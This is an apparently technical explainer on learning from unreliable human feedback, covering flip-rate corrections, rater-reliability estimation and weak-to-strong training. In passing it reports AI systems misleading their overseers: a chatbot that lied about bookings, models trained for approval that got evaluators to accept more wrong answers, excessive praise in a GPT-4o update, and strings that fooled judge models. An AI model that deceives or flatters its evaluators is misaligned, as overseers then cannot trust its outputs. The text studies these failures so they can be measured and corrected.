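If training removes the mistakes that people notice, the remaining mistakes will be ones they missed. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute apply this to AI systems that do research on AI safety. They argue that training for human approval will make errors in such research harder to find, even if the systems aren't trying to sabotage it.

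In a hypothetical example, an AI writes reports that contain 20 mistakes on average, 10 plain and 10 subtle. Reviewers catch 90% of the plain ones and 10% of the subtle ones, so they find 10 of the 20. Training then removes each kind of mistake in proportion to how often reviewers catch it, which leaves 1 plain mistake and 9 subtle ones. The reports now contain half as many mistakes, but reviewers find only 1.8 of the remaining 10. If their managers still believe that reviewers catch half of all mistakes, they will conclude that another 1.8 went unnoticed, when the real number is 8.2.

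In this example, slightly fewer mistakes get past the reviewers than before (8.2 instead of 10), so the harm is misplaced confidence. Things get worse if training also turns plain mistakes into subtle ones. That seems to have happened in Wen and colleagues' experiments, where the models' accuracy barely changed but evaluators accepted more of the wrong answers.

Human researchers also make mistakes that their reviewers miss, and most sciences eventually correct them because later experiments fail. Bowkis and colleagues doubt this would work for a judgement that a powerful new AI is safe, since acting on a wrong judgement could be catastrophic before anyone discovers the error. They also expect AI systems to make mistakes that reviewers aren't used to, and AI systems that share the same training to repeat a mistake across many reports. They argue this without measuring how quickly errors become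 harder to catch, and they acknowledge that many errors by current models are still fairly easy to spot.

### Why many trained systems remain useful

People prefer models trained by RLHF to the raw pretrained models, often for good reasons. One explanation is that, as the optimists point out, language models get most of their abilities from pretraining. The robot hand, by contrast, started with random movements and had only human approval to learn from. But a good starting point is not enough by itself, since the chatbot that learned to lie about bookings had been through both pretraining and safety training.

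Developers also usually stop well before the extremes. In the selection example, the best of 100 outputs is much better than a random one, though not as good as its score suggests. In the experiments on overoptimisation, moderate optimisation raised true quality before further optimisation lowered it. To stop near the peak, developers need a more reliable measure of quality than the score they are optimising. Stiennon and colleagues could use people's ratings to find the peak. In the reading and programming experiments, people's approval went up while accuracy stayed about the same, so developers who relied on approval would have had no reason to stop.

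It also helps to keep collecting feedback during training. Christiano and colleagues found in 2017 that their method worked poorly if they collected all the comparisons at the start. An agent trained this way on the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless rallies. When people kept judging the agent's latest behaviour, they could mark such habits down. The InstructGPT team also collected some comparisons on outputs from newer policies. A rougher version of this process took place when OpenAI quickly withdrew the GPT-4o update after the public noticed problems that the company's tests had missed.

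New feedback corrects a fault only if someone can see it. People could recognise a garbled summary, an endless rally or excessive praise when they saw it, but they were much worse at recognising a false argument with invented statistics or a program that failed only on difficult inputs. Wen and colleagues warn that developers who check a few outputs by eye can be misled in the same way as their evaluators.

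## Correcting for unreliable feedback

When developers can't get better feedback, they can try to correct the feedback they have. Statisticians worked on this problem long before RLHF, and many methods for correcting preference comparisons adapt theirs. Every correction assumes something about how the errors arise. The most common assumption is that they are random flips, which are the least harmful kind of error.

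### Known flip rates

Suppose the labels contain random flips at a known rate p. In 2013, Nagarajan Natarajan and colleagues showed how to change the training loss so that the flips cancel on average. Write L(A) for the usual loss from a vote for A and L(B) for the usual loss from a vote for B. The corrected loss for a vote for A is

$$\tilde{L}(A) = \frac{(1-p)\,L(A) - p\,L(B)}{1-2p}$$

and the corrected loss for a vote for B swaps the two letters. In the earlier example with scores of 2 and 1, a vote for A adds a loss of 0.31 and a vote for B adds 1.31. With a flip rate of 25%, the corrected losses are −0.19 and 1.81. If the teacher really chose A, the recorded vote is A 75% of the time and B 25% of the time. The average corrected loss is then 0.75 × (−0.19) + 0.25 × 1.81 = 0.31, exactly what a vote for A would add if there were no flips.

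The correction removes the distortion, but it can't recover the information the flips destroyed. In the example, the difference between the two losses doubles from 1 to 2, and at a flip rate of 45% it would be 10. Each vote, right or wrong, has a much larger effect, so the result depends more on chance and the learner still needs more data.

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan applied the correction to DPO in *Provably Robust DPO* (2024). They proved a limit on how far the resulting policy can fall short of the best one. In their experiments, this policy won more comparisons than policies trained with plain DPO or *label smoothing*, a simpler method that treats each vote as slightly uncertain.

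In plain DPO, each vote moves the policy with a weight of 1 − P, where P is the probability that the policy's implied rewards already give to that vote. The correction adds p/(1 − 2p) to this weight, where p is the flip rate, so it adds 0.5 when p is 25%. On an obvious pair, the 75% of votes that are right then have a weight of about 0.5 each, and the 25% that are wrong have a weight of about 1.5 each in the other direction, so they balance. But many datasets have only one vote per pair. If that vote is wrong and the model can memorise it, no other vote on the pair offsets it, and its weight never falls below 0.5 at this flip rate. Label smoothing instead subtracts p from the weight, so a vote has no effect once the model gives it a probability of 1 − p.

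Developers must also find out the flip rate. Gupta and Joshi describe a team that estimated how often a rule-based checker rejected right answers by sending about 10% of its rejections to a small second verifier. With the checker's natural errors, correcting for this rate raised scores by 1.2 to 2.8 points. But in Zhu and Kang's experiments, where the answer key contained the model's own mistakes, a similar correction failed even with the true error rates. Those errors depended on the question, so a single rate can't describe them.

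In *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, Im and Li (2025) proved that DPO and several related methods can tolerate random flips without correction. They assume that the model's internal representations form two clusters, one for each correct answer, and that training stops after a limited number of steps. If the clusters are tight and far apart, and there are enough examples, the error rate on new examples stays close to zero until the flip rate p approaches one half. With looser clusters, the number of examples needed grows at least as fast as 1/(1 − 2p)², ignoring logarithmic factors.

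They tested this by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on statements that express a trait or its opposite. For "desire to remove safety precautions", the clusters were close together and accuracy fell early as the flip rate rose. For a trait whose clusters were more than three times as far apart, accuracy fell only at much higher flip rates. A version of the model already trained to follow instructions separated the clusters better and tolerated more flips.

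Im and Li expect the guarantee to hold with the average flip probability when the probability varies between examples. This can only be right if the probabilities are unrelated to the examples' content, since the average can be below one half even when most raters mislabel a particular kind of example.

### More raters

Several raters can judge the same pair and vote. If each is right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of five is right 84% of the time. If every rater instead misjudges the same fifth of the pairs, each must be right on 87.5% of the rest to keep the same 70% average.

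| Raters per pair | Majority right, independent errors | Majority right, a fifth of pairs mislead everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 5 | 84% | 79% |
| 25 | 98% | 80% |

The values in the last column never exceed 80%, however many raters are used. Agreement rates would hide this problem, because two raters agree on about 83% of pairs when some pairs mislead everyone, compared with 58% when their errors are independent.

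Automatic judges have this problem too. A study that Gupta and Joshi cite found that the votes of nine leading language models were worth only about two independent ones. By the standard formula for averages, n votes whose errors have correlation ρ are worth n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent votes. If the study's figure follows this formula, the correlation is about 0.44, and even a thousand such judges would be worth fewer than 2.3 independent ones. In the same study, combining the votes in ways that allow for the correlation closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting.

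Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, worked out how shared and individual biases limit training. In their setting, M sources compare the agent's latest behaviour with a fixed reference policy in each of K rounds. The sources may be biased, but the bias of each one, added up over all rounds, is at most ω. Apart from constants and logarithms, the agent's total shortfall from the best policy is at most

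$$\sqrt{K/M} + \omega$$

Over 10,000 rounds, the first term is 100 with one source and 10 with 100 sources. If ω is 50, the second term is 50 in both cases. Shi and colleagues proved that no algorithm can avoid this second term in the worst case. They also gave an example where pooling all the votes as if they were unbiased makes the shortfall grow as ω√K, which would be 5,000 here.

A lasting bias is worse than these figures show. A source whose choice probabilities are off by five percentage points in every round has an ω of 500 after 10,000 rounds and 5,000 after 100,000. Because ω grows in proportion to the number of rounds, the guarantee allows the same average shortfall per round however long training lasts.

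### Estimating reliability without an answer key

A majority vote counts a careless rater as much as a careful one. In 1979, the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method that estimates each rater's error rates and the right answers together. It may seem impossible to measure accuracy without knowing any of the answers, but agreement rates contain the necessary information. If raters i and j are right with probabilities q_i and q_j, whichever answer is correct, and they err independently, their agreement rate a_ij satisfies

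$$2a_{ij} - 1 = (2q_i - 1)(2q_j - 1)$$

Three raters give three such equations for three unknowns. For example, if the first rater agrees with each of the others on 58% of pairs, and the others agree with each other on 52%, then the first is right 90% of the time and the others 60%. When the first rater chooses A and the other two choose B, the odds in favour of A are 9 × (2/3) × (2/3) = 4 to 1, so the first rater's vote should override the majority.

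Dawid and Skene's procedure does this for many raters and more than two answers. It starts with a provisional answer for each item, such as the majority vote. For each provisional answer, it counts how often each rater gives each possible answer. It uses these error rates to recalculate the probability of each answer for each item, then updates the error rates, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change.

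The equations have a second solution, in which the first rater is right 10% of the time, the others are right 40% of the time, and every answer is reversed. Choosing between the two solutions requires assuming that most raters do better than chance.

Shared errors are harder to deal with. Suppose Anna works with two raters like Ben, and each of the three is wrong on 10% of pairs. Anna agrees with each of the other two on 82% of pairs, and they agree with each other on every pair. The equations then imply that the other two are always right and that Anna is right 82% of the time. As a result, the method treats the longer summary as the right answer and overrides Anna whenever she correctly prefers a shorter one.

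In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) used Dawid and Skene's method to prepare data for training chatbots. They estimated the reliability of 227 raters in MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons, then dropped the pairs whose most probable answer was a tie. These made up 29% of pairs, compared with 12% under ordinary voting. In training, they gave more weight to pairs on which reliable raters agreed.

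Their method raised the win rate of a Llama model trained by DPO from 43.7% to 46.6% on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests. When they left out the reliability estimates, the win rate fell to 42.5%, so the estimates seem to matter. But dropping the pairs that raters themselves had felt least confident about gave 45.2%, about half the improvement for much less effort. Gains were larger with some other training methods, but a Qwen model trained by DPO did slightly worse on the same test.

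Some raters in MultiPref got very low reliability scores mainly because they had labelled too few pairs for a stable estimate. A second dataset did not identify its raters, so Huang and colleagues treated the first label for every pair as one rater's work, the second as another's, and so on. Training still improved in most tests, which suggests that part of the benefit comes from removing contested pairs rather than from knowing who is reliable. In datasets with only one label per pair, such as those for InstructGPT and the Reddit summaries, raters cannot be compared on the same pair.

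### Raters who are consistently wrong

A rater who always chooses the worse output is as informative as one who always chooses the better, provided that the learner knows to reverse the votes. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, gave each rater k a trust value α_k, which the system learns along with the reward:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \text{sigmoid}(\alpha_k(r(A) - r(B)))$$

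This is the rationality β of a Boltzmann-rational teacher, except that it can be negative. A positive value means that the rater's votes count as usual, a value near zero means that they hardly count, and a negative value reverses them. The raters don't need to judge the same pairs, because all their votes train a single reward model.

The researchers tested this on simulated robots with simulated raters. With four raters, one of whom always preferred the worse clip, a robot learning to sweep an object into a hole succeeded about 85% of the time, compared with 100% when trained on the true reward. A standard method that trusted all raters equally almost never succeeded. On a walking task with 500 comparisons, two reliable raters, two random ones and one contrary one produced an average return of 533. Replacing the contrary rater with a third random one reduced the return to 263.

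Reversing the reward and every trust value together leaves all the predictions unchanged, so the votes alone can't determine which version is right. Hosseini and colleagues start training with zero reward for everything and equal trust in everyone, so the majority sets the direction. The system learned the right reward in all 200 runs with three reliable raters and one contrary rater, but learned its reverse in all 200 runs with one reliable rater and three contrary ones. When training started from large random rewards, the system found the right direction in only 36% of the runs with a reliable majority.

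This method wouldn't correct Ben, who is right on 90% of pairs and so would get a high trust value. Hosseini and colleagues also warn that if people disagree because their values differ, the method may treat a minority's sincere votes as errors and train the policy to do the opposite of what the minority wants.

### Errors that depend on the comparison

Other methods try to find the individual labels that are wrong. *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Bukharin, Hong et al., 2024) treats wrong labels as rare outliers. It gives each comparison its own adjustment to the gap between the two responses' scores, and training penalises the total size of the adjustments, so most stay at zero. When one label conflicts sharply with the rest, adjusting that comparison adds less to the training loss than distorting the scores of many others.

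They proved that the method finds both the true reward and the outliers as the data grow, provided that the number of outliers grows more slowly than the dataset. That is a demanding condition for human raters. If 10% of votes are misclicks, the number of misclicks grows as fast as the dataset, so the proof doesn't cover raters with a constant error rate. The method did improve robustness in experiments on robots and language models.

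*When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) lets the probability that a vote is flipped vary between comparisons. A small model estimates this probability from features such as the length of the replies, how predictable their wording is, and the gap between their implied rewards. Training alternates between this model and the policy. If the estimate for a pair is above one half, the vote counts in the opposite direction.

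To test the method, they reversed labels according to a simulated error model built on the same kinds of features, then trained a language model with 1 billion parameters. The table gives its accuracy at picking the better reply on clean data from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset:

| Method | No added flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 68.2% | 58.6% | 51.9% |
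| Label smoothing | 67.2% | 59.0% | 53.9% |
| Robust DPO | 70.1% | 61.7% | 47.7% |
| Flip probability from features | 73.1% | 69.8% | 70.8% |

Robust DPO, which assumes the same flip rate for all pairs, did worse than plain DPO at 40% flips. The new method improved replies less than it improved accuracy. At 40% flips, its win rate was 69.8%, against 67.3% for the best alternative. On a second dataset, the difference was 24.5 points.

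These tests favour the method, because the simulated errors followed a rule of roughly the form it looks for. Its two main proofs also depend on each other. One shows that the policy learns the right preferences if the flip probabilities are correct, and the other shows that the flip probabilities converge if the preferences are correct. The labels alone aren't enough to separate preferences from errors. If 60% of votes on one kind of pair go to A, perhaps 60% of people prefer A and nobody errs, or perhaps everyone prefers A and 40% of the votes are flipped.

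The choice of features limits which errors the method can represent. Xu and colleagues use the average length of the two replies and the size of the difference between them, but not which reply is longer. The method can therefore represent a rater who gets lost in long texts, but not Ben, whose mistakes depend on whether the better reply is the shorter one.

### Noise that defeats a noise filter

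Filters flag suspicious labels without modelling what causes the errors. RIME, a leading filter for learning from comparisons on simulated robots, keeps labels that fit the reward model's predictions and discards or reverses those that conflict strongly with them. This works well for scattered flipped labels, because most of the other labels contradict them. But if the reward model has learned a bias from the raters, the biased labels will fit its predictions and some correct labels will conflict with them.

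Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, tested RIME with errors that depend on the clips. Gupta and Joshi cite this study as evidence that the structure of errors matters in preference learning as well as in training with verifiers. The table gives the average return of three simulated robots after training with 30% of labels reversed:

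| Which labels are reversed | Walker | HalfCheetah | Quadruped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 363 | 473 | 313 |
| Clips that differ most in the force on the joints | 625 | 440 | 216 |
| Clips with the closest predicted rewards | 498 | 182 | 195 |
| Clips with close predicted rewards that also look alike | 369 | 295 | 156 |

On HalfCheetah and Quadruped, random flips did the least harm. With 40% of labels reversed, HalfCheetah's return was 309 when the flips were random but almost zero when the errors were on similar clips with close predicted rewards. When the reward model is unsure, a wrong label doesn't strongly contradict its prediction, so the filter is unlikely to remove it. But the results for Walker were mostly the opposite, and the figures are averages of only five runs, which varied widely.

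Li and colleagues also compared RIME with three methods that have no filter. RIME failed to come first in 94% of the HalfCheetah settings, 63% of the Walker settings and 56% of the Quadruped settings. If all four methods were equally good, RIME would fail to come first 75% of the time, so only the HalfCheetah result suggests that filtering hurts performance.

Errors that depend on the clips can also be fairly harmless. In another test, a small vision-language model compared images of a pole balancing on a cart and was wrong 46% of the time. The agent still learned far better from these comparisons than from ones flipped at random at the same rate, because most of the model's mistakes involved images that looked alike and deserved similar rewards.

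A different approach is to rely less on individual comparisons. Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz (2025), in *Similarity as Reward Alignment*, learned a single representation of all the preferred clips and rewarded the agent for behaviour similar to it. Performance stayed stable with up to 20% of labels reversed but fell at 40%, as it did for every other method they tried. Random mistakes tend to average out in such a representation, but any feature that raters wrongly favour would be common among the preferred clips and so become part of it.

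### A small trusted dataset

Suppose a third of the labels come from raters who judge quality, a third from raters who prefer longer responses, and a third from raters who prefer a confident tone. Each group is consistent, so the labels alone are not enough to identify which group judges quality. At best, a learner can return three reward models, one of which is good.

Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant studied this situation in *Learning from Untrusted Data* (2016). They assume that some share of the data is genuine and that the rest could be anything, including data designed to mislead. When the genuine share is half or less, no method can always identify the right answer, but some methods produce a short list with at least one answer close to it. This is called *list-decodable learning*. A few verified examples can then show which answer on the list to use.

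Choosing from a list of candidate reward models takes much less trusted data than learning one from scratch. A reward model that learned quality from Anna and one that learned length from Ben disagree on about 10% of pairs, so 44 random pairs have a 99% chance of including at least one whose trusted label separates the two models. If the developers pick a pair in which the shorter summary is better, one trusted label is enough. Learning a reward with thousands of unknown parameters from trusted labels alone would generally take thousands of labels.

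However, trusted data can only help pick an accurate answer if the list contains one. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) points out that earlier algorithms produced lists of low accuracy, so the answer picked was inaccurate too. These results also concern statistical problems such as estimating an average, which are much simpler than training a chatbot.

Evidence from training with verifiers supports aiming trusted labels at doubtful cases. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which a model trained on its own majority answers, which often leads to collapse. Correct labels for 20% of the problems prevented the collapse when the researchers chose which problems to label, but not when they picked them at random.

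Training on trusted examples of one fault may not protect a model against others. Another team in the survey retrained a judging model on short strings that had caused it to accept wrong answers. The average number of wrong answers it accepted during a training run fell from 655 to 42. A new search then found other strings that still worked 9% to 31% of the time.

### Errors that labels can reveal

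Without trusted examples, developers can detect a wrong label only when it conflicts with other labels. Misclicks conflict with votes on similar pairs, so developers can estimate how common they are by assuming that most votes are right. Careless or contrary raters disagree with their colleagues, and developers can identify them if most of those colleagues are reliable and err independently. A bias that only some raters have may appear as repeated disagreement on one kind of pair, but developers can't tell from the labels which side is biased.

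A bias that all raters share produces no disagreement among them. If every rater were like Ben, whose votes could reflect either a taste for long summaries or a mistake about quality, developers would need a verified answer on a pair where the longer summary is not the better one, or some other knowledge of how people judge summaries.

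## Students that outperform their teachers

Labels alone can't expose a bias that every teacher shares, but a learner may have other information. A large language model is trained on a great deal of text about medicine, law and programming before anyone rates its answers. It may therefore have learned more about what makes an answer good than its teacher knows, and further training may only need to elicit that knowledge.

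Suppose a simple program labels 1,000 film reviews as positive or negative, and mislabels the 100 that are sarcastic. A large model trained on these labels could learn to judge whether a review is positive, which fits 900 of them, or to do the same but reverse the answer for sarcastic reviews, which fits all 1,000. If it trains on only 30 labels, about three of them wrong, it will probably learn the first rule and do better than its teacher, because it can interpret sarcasm. If it trains on all 1,000, it may learn the second rule and repeat the teacher's mistakes.

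*Weak-to-strong training* means training a more capable student model on labels from a less capable teacher. A 2025 forum post, *Weak-To-Strong Generalization*, compares the student to someone learning from a textbook full of typos. A reader who considers only grammatical sentences can't learn the typos, so they learn roughly what a corrected book would have taught.

### A small model as the teacher

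The best-known experiments come from a paper with the same title as the post. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used small models in place of human teachers. They fine-tuned a small model on correct labels and had it label new examples, then fine-tuned a larger model on the small model's labels. They also trained a copy of the larger model on correct labels, to find out how well it could do. Their measure of success is

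$$\text{performance gap recovered} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{teacher}}{\text{student trained on correct labels} - \text{teacher}}$$

In one test, the teacher was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012 that got 56.6% of the test images right. Its student, a newer vision model, got 64.2% right, and would have got 74.9% if trained on correct labels. The student therefore recovered 7.6 of a possible 18.3 points, or 42%.

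The main experiments used OpenAI's GPT-4 family, in which the largest model was pretrained with about ten million times as much computation as the smallest. The tasks came from 22 sets of yes-or-no questions about language, chess puzzles in which the model had to find the best move, and the data used to train ChatGPT's reward models.

| Task | Gap recovered with plain training | What helped |
|---|---|---|
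| Language | Over 20% even with very weak teachers, often over 50% for the largest students | Rewarding confidence in the student's own answers |
| Chess | Near zero with the smallest teachers, over 40% when teacher and student were close in size | Training a chain of models of increasing size, each on the previous one's labels |
| Reward modelling | About 10%, almost never over 20% | Training the student on the text of the replies first, which added 10 to 20 points |

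Students almost always did better than their teachers. EleutherAI, a research group that works on open models, also found gains on every dataset it tried except four, where all the models were already nearly perfect. But results were worst on reward modelling, the task that matters most for RLHF. Burns and colleagues concluded that plain RLHF would probably work poorly for models much more capable than people.

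### Letting the student disagree

In plain training, the student's target is the probability that the teacher gives to each answer. Burns and colleagues tried mixing in the student's own verdict:

$$\text{target} = (1-\alpha) \times \text{teacher's probability} + \alpha \times \text{student's verdict}$$

The verdict is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". The weight α starts at zero and rises to 0.75 for the largest students over the first fifth of training, so the teacher has the most influence at the beginning. If the teacher then gives "yes" a probability of 0.3 after this rise but the student leans towards "yes", the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 ≈ 0.83. This target makes the student more confident in its answer even though the teacher disagrees.

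With this *confidence term*, the largest student trained by the smallest teacher typically recovered nearly 80% of the gap on the language tasks, up from about 25% without it. The term was slightly worse than plain training for small students and lowered performance on some datasets. To stop the student from giving the same answer to everything, the researchers set the threshold for "yes" so that half of each batch fell on each side. That works for balanced yes-or-no questions but doesn't carry over easily to writing an essay.

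The method also assumes that the student is usually right when it confidently disagrees with the teacher. This is plausible for questions of fact, but less so where the teacher's answer reflects what the designers want and the student has picked up a different standard from pretraining.

### Errors that are easy to copy

In an appendix, Burns and colleagues varied how easily the student could predict the teacher's mistakes. They trained linear classifiers on the internal features of a language model. The teacher could use only some of the features and the student could use all of them, so the student could reproduce the teacher's answers exactly, and it hardly improved on the teacher. When the researchers replaced the teacher's mistakes with the same number of randomly flipped labels, the student became much more accurate than the labels it was trained on.

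They then added random flips on top of the predictable teacher's own mistakes. The student ended up about as accurate as the teacher had been before the flips, because it learned the teacher's systematic errors but not the random ones.

In an extreme test with language models, every question included a sentence giving the teacher's answer, such as "I think this is correct", and then asked what the student thought. The student could imitate the teacher simply by repeating that answer. On average it recovered 0.2% of the gap, compared with about 20% on the original questions. With the confidence term, it recovered 4.6%, compared with about 80% on the original questions.

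The student's advantage on the original questions therefore depended on the teacher's mistakes being hard to predict. The experiment doesn't show how hard human mistakes are to predict, and few real errors are as easy to copy as an answer printed in the question.

### How much the students copied

These results also became part of the argument over Yudkowsky's warning about systematic errors, alongside the dispute about mislabelled digits. Wentworth estimated from the paper's charts that copying was already the main cause of the students' errors on language tasks:

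| | Share of questions | Student repeats teacher's answer | Student's errors, as a share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher right | 60% | 90% | 6% |
| Teacher wrong | 40% | 70% | 28% |

By this estimate, the student is wrong in 34% of cases and makes the same mistake as the teacher in 28% of all cases. Wentworth attributed all of these shared mistakes to copying.

Another commenter replied that the student would have made many of these mistakes anyway. Some questions are hard for both models, and models built the same way tend to have similar weaknesses. A teacher and student of the same size make nearly the same mistakes even when both learn from correct labels, so shared wrong answers don't prove that the student copied the teacher.

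The reply is right about the method, but the published figures still imply a lot of copying. Burns and colleagues report an average accuracy of 82% for models fine-tuned on correct labels, on a subset of the language tasks. If that figure applies here, the student would still have 18 of its 34 points of error with a perfect teacher, and the weak labels cause the other 16. At most 6 of those 16 can come from questions that the teacher got right, so at least 10 of Wentworth's 28 points are due to the teacher's mistakes. The calculation is rough because the figures come from different sets of tasks and models. It implies that the student recovered 6 of the 22 points between the teacher's accuracy and 82%. That is 27%, close to the 25% reported for the smallest teacher and largest student.

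The confidence term supports the same conclusion. Adding it changed only the training target, yet students repeated far fewer of the teacher's mistakes, so they must have been able to answer many of those questions correctly.

But larger students copied less. This counts against the prediction that better learners will copy more, at least for teachers of this kind. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models may have difficulty fitting the errors of smaller pretrained models when data is limited.

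To measure how much a student copies its teacher's errors, researchers could train one copy of the student on correct labels and another on the teacher's labels. They would then look at the questions that the teacher gets wrong and the first copy gets right. If the second copy gets these wrong, the teacher's labels are the likely cause. Training a third copy on the correct labels, with the examples in a different order, would show how many answers change by chance.

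*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) divides test questions this way, into four groups according to whether the teacher is right and whether a student trained on correct labels is right. Across many combinations of models and tasks, it also found that students gained less when their errors before training were more similar to the teacher's (a correlation of −0.85). Much of this correlation exists because similar models also tend to be close in accuracy, which leaves less to gain. After allowing for the difference in accuracy, the correlation was −0.35. Shared errors therefore seem to matter in themselves, as the reply to Wentworth suggested, though less than the first figure implies.

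### When more labels make the student worse

With unlimited labels, a student could learn to match its teacher exactly, including its systematic errors, and would then recover none of the gap. Burns and colleagues saw signs of this when the student was much larger than the teacher. The student's accuracy often rose and then fell during its first pass through the data. Stopping at the best moment would have recovered another 15 points of the gap on language tasks and 5 on reward modelling, but the researchers needed correct labels to find that moment.

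Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, found a similar pattern when they analysed a simple image network teaching a more flexible one. With plenty of data, the student corrects the teacher's labels early in training, but further training can make the student worse. The student memorises its labels when data is scarce, and whether this does harm depends on how much data there is.

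A shortage of labels can even help a student that has no other advantage. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) considers a teacher and student that are the same kind of linear model, trained by the same rule. If the model has 1,000 parameters and the student sees 200 labelled examples, those examples determine its parameters in only 200 directions. The student can therefore fit all 200 labels perfectly and still be unable to reproduce the teacher.

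Whether a student can remove an error also depends on where the error came from. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (2026) splits a teacher's error into *variance*, which comes from chance features of its training data, and *bias*, which would remain on average if someone retrained the teacher on fresh data. When variance dominates, there is always a student whose error falls faster than the teacher's as the data grow. A student can also reduce bias, but only under further conditions.

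The gains can be large in favourable cases. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) describes simplified two-layer networks in which the student's error shrinks as the square of the teacher's, so cutting the teacher's error to a tenth cuts the student's to about a hundredth. This rate matches a known lower limit, so no student in that setting can improve faster. For other target functions and stopping times, the improvement was smaller or disappeared.

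Other theories are closer to the example of the sarcastic reviews. Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, showed that a student can learn the easy features of a task from its teacher and get the hard ones from its own pretraining. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) treats the similarity between the two models' internal representations as a key influence on how much the student improves on its teacher. It finds that some students need early stopping or a complexity penalty to avoid fitting the teacher's errors.

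These results come from simplified models and don't show when a large language model will start to copy people. The forum post about typos predicts that copying will return once the student is strong enough, and suggests limiting the total influence of the teacher's labels, however many there are. It compares the student to a computer emulating an old video game console, which must be much more powerful than the console to reproduce its behaviour faithfully. Likewise, a student may need to be far stronger than its teacher, not just slightly stronger, to imitate it.

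### Using comparisons to correct demonstrations

In most of these experiments, the student only classifies things. In *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision*, Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) had students write answers. A small model supervised both stages of ordinary training. It first wrote demonstrations for the student to imitate, and a second version of it then compared pairs of the student's answers. The tasks were school mathematics problems, database queries, and following instructions while refusing harmful ones. The students had 7 billion or 70 billion parameters, and the teachers had 2 billion or 7 billion.

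Imitating the demonstrations already made the students better than their teachers, but they were still much worse than students trained on correct demonstrations. DPO on the comparisons gave little or no further improvement, although it should have closed some of the remaining gap.

Ye and colleagues explain this by the conflicting effects of a strong KL penalty. DPO needs one to avoid overoptimisation when comparisons are unreliable. But a strong penalty also keeps the student close to the starting model, and so preserves the mistakes that model learned from the demonstrations.

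Their alternative, *iterative label refinement*, uses the comparisons to improve the demonstrations instead:

1. Split the demonstrations into two halves and train a model on each.
2. Have each model write new answers to the questions in the half it has not seen.
3. Ask the teacher to compare each new answer with the existing demonstration.
4. Replace the demonstration if the teacher prefers the new answer, up to a limit of 15% of the dataset per round.
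5. Train a new student on the revised demonstrations, starting again from the pretrained model.

Splitting the data matters because a model tends to repeat mistakes it has memorised, and starting again with a new student avoids carrying over the previous one's errors.

The table gives the percentage of mathematics problems that a 7-billion-parameter student solved with a 2-billion-parameter teacher:

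| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 35.9 | 35.2 | 34.6 | 34.1 |
| DPO with label smoothing | 35.9 | 35.4 | 35.6 | 35.3 |
| Robust DPO | 35.7 | 34.9 | 33.9 | 33.9 |
| Iterative label refinement | 36.5 | 37.4 | 38.5 | 37.9 |

Refinement also did better than DPO on the other tasks, and on mathematics with a 70-billion-parameter student. Robust DPO, which corrects for randomly flipped preferences, did not help, probably because the small model's errors were systematic. The comparisons were unreliable but still necessary, since performance fell on every task when the researchers replaced demonstrations with the student's answers without asking the teacher.

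The researchers repeated the experiment with people, limiting their time to make them less reliable. Online workers had one to two minutes to write each of 1,000 demonstrations, and 30 seconds to a minute for each comparison. One worker, asked to explain the "random forest" method in machine learning, described a forest missing from maps. Another worker later chose the model's correct explanation over that answer. Over two rounds, refinement improved a 70-billion-parameter student more than DPO did, as judged by GPT-4o.

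This is good evidence that people's poor demonstrations can train a model whose answers they then prefer, but weaker evidence about poor comparisons. The results looked most like the simulations with unreliable demonstrations but reliable comparisons, so the workers could apparently still judge the answers well in under a minute. If all the raters were like Ben, refinement would gradually fill the dataset with long answers, though probably more slowly than RLHF would, because each comparison offers only two answers and the policy never searches for the highest score.

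### Better methods from automated research

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to nine copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people preferred, using a teacher with 0.5 billion parameters and a student with 4 billion. Two human researchers had spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered at most 23% of the gap. The AI agents recovered 97% in a combined 800 hours, at a cost of about $18,000.

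One of their methods, which recovered 93%, relies on the student's answers being consistent. If reply A is better than reply B, it should still be better when B comes first. The method looks for a pattern in the student's internal activations that gives consistent answers, and gives the most weight to teacher labels that agree with that pattern. It then adjusts the student to be confident and consistent. Another method, which recovered 78%, estimates how likely the teacher is to be wrong on each example, much as the methods for weighting human annotators estimate each annotator's reliability.

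These results are far better than those Burns and colleagues got on reward modelling, but the models and data were different. The agents also had help that developers would lack when nobody can judge the answers reliably. They could submit predictions as often as they liked, and each time they received a score based on correct labels. The student never trained on those labels, but the agents used the scores to choose its training method.

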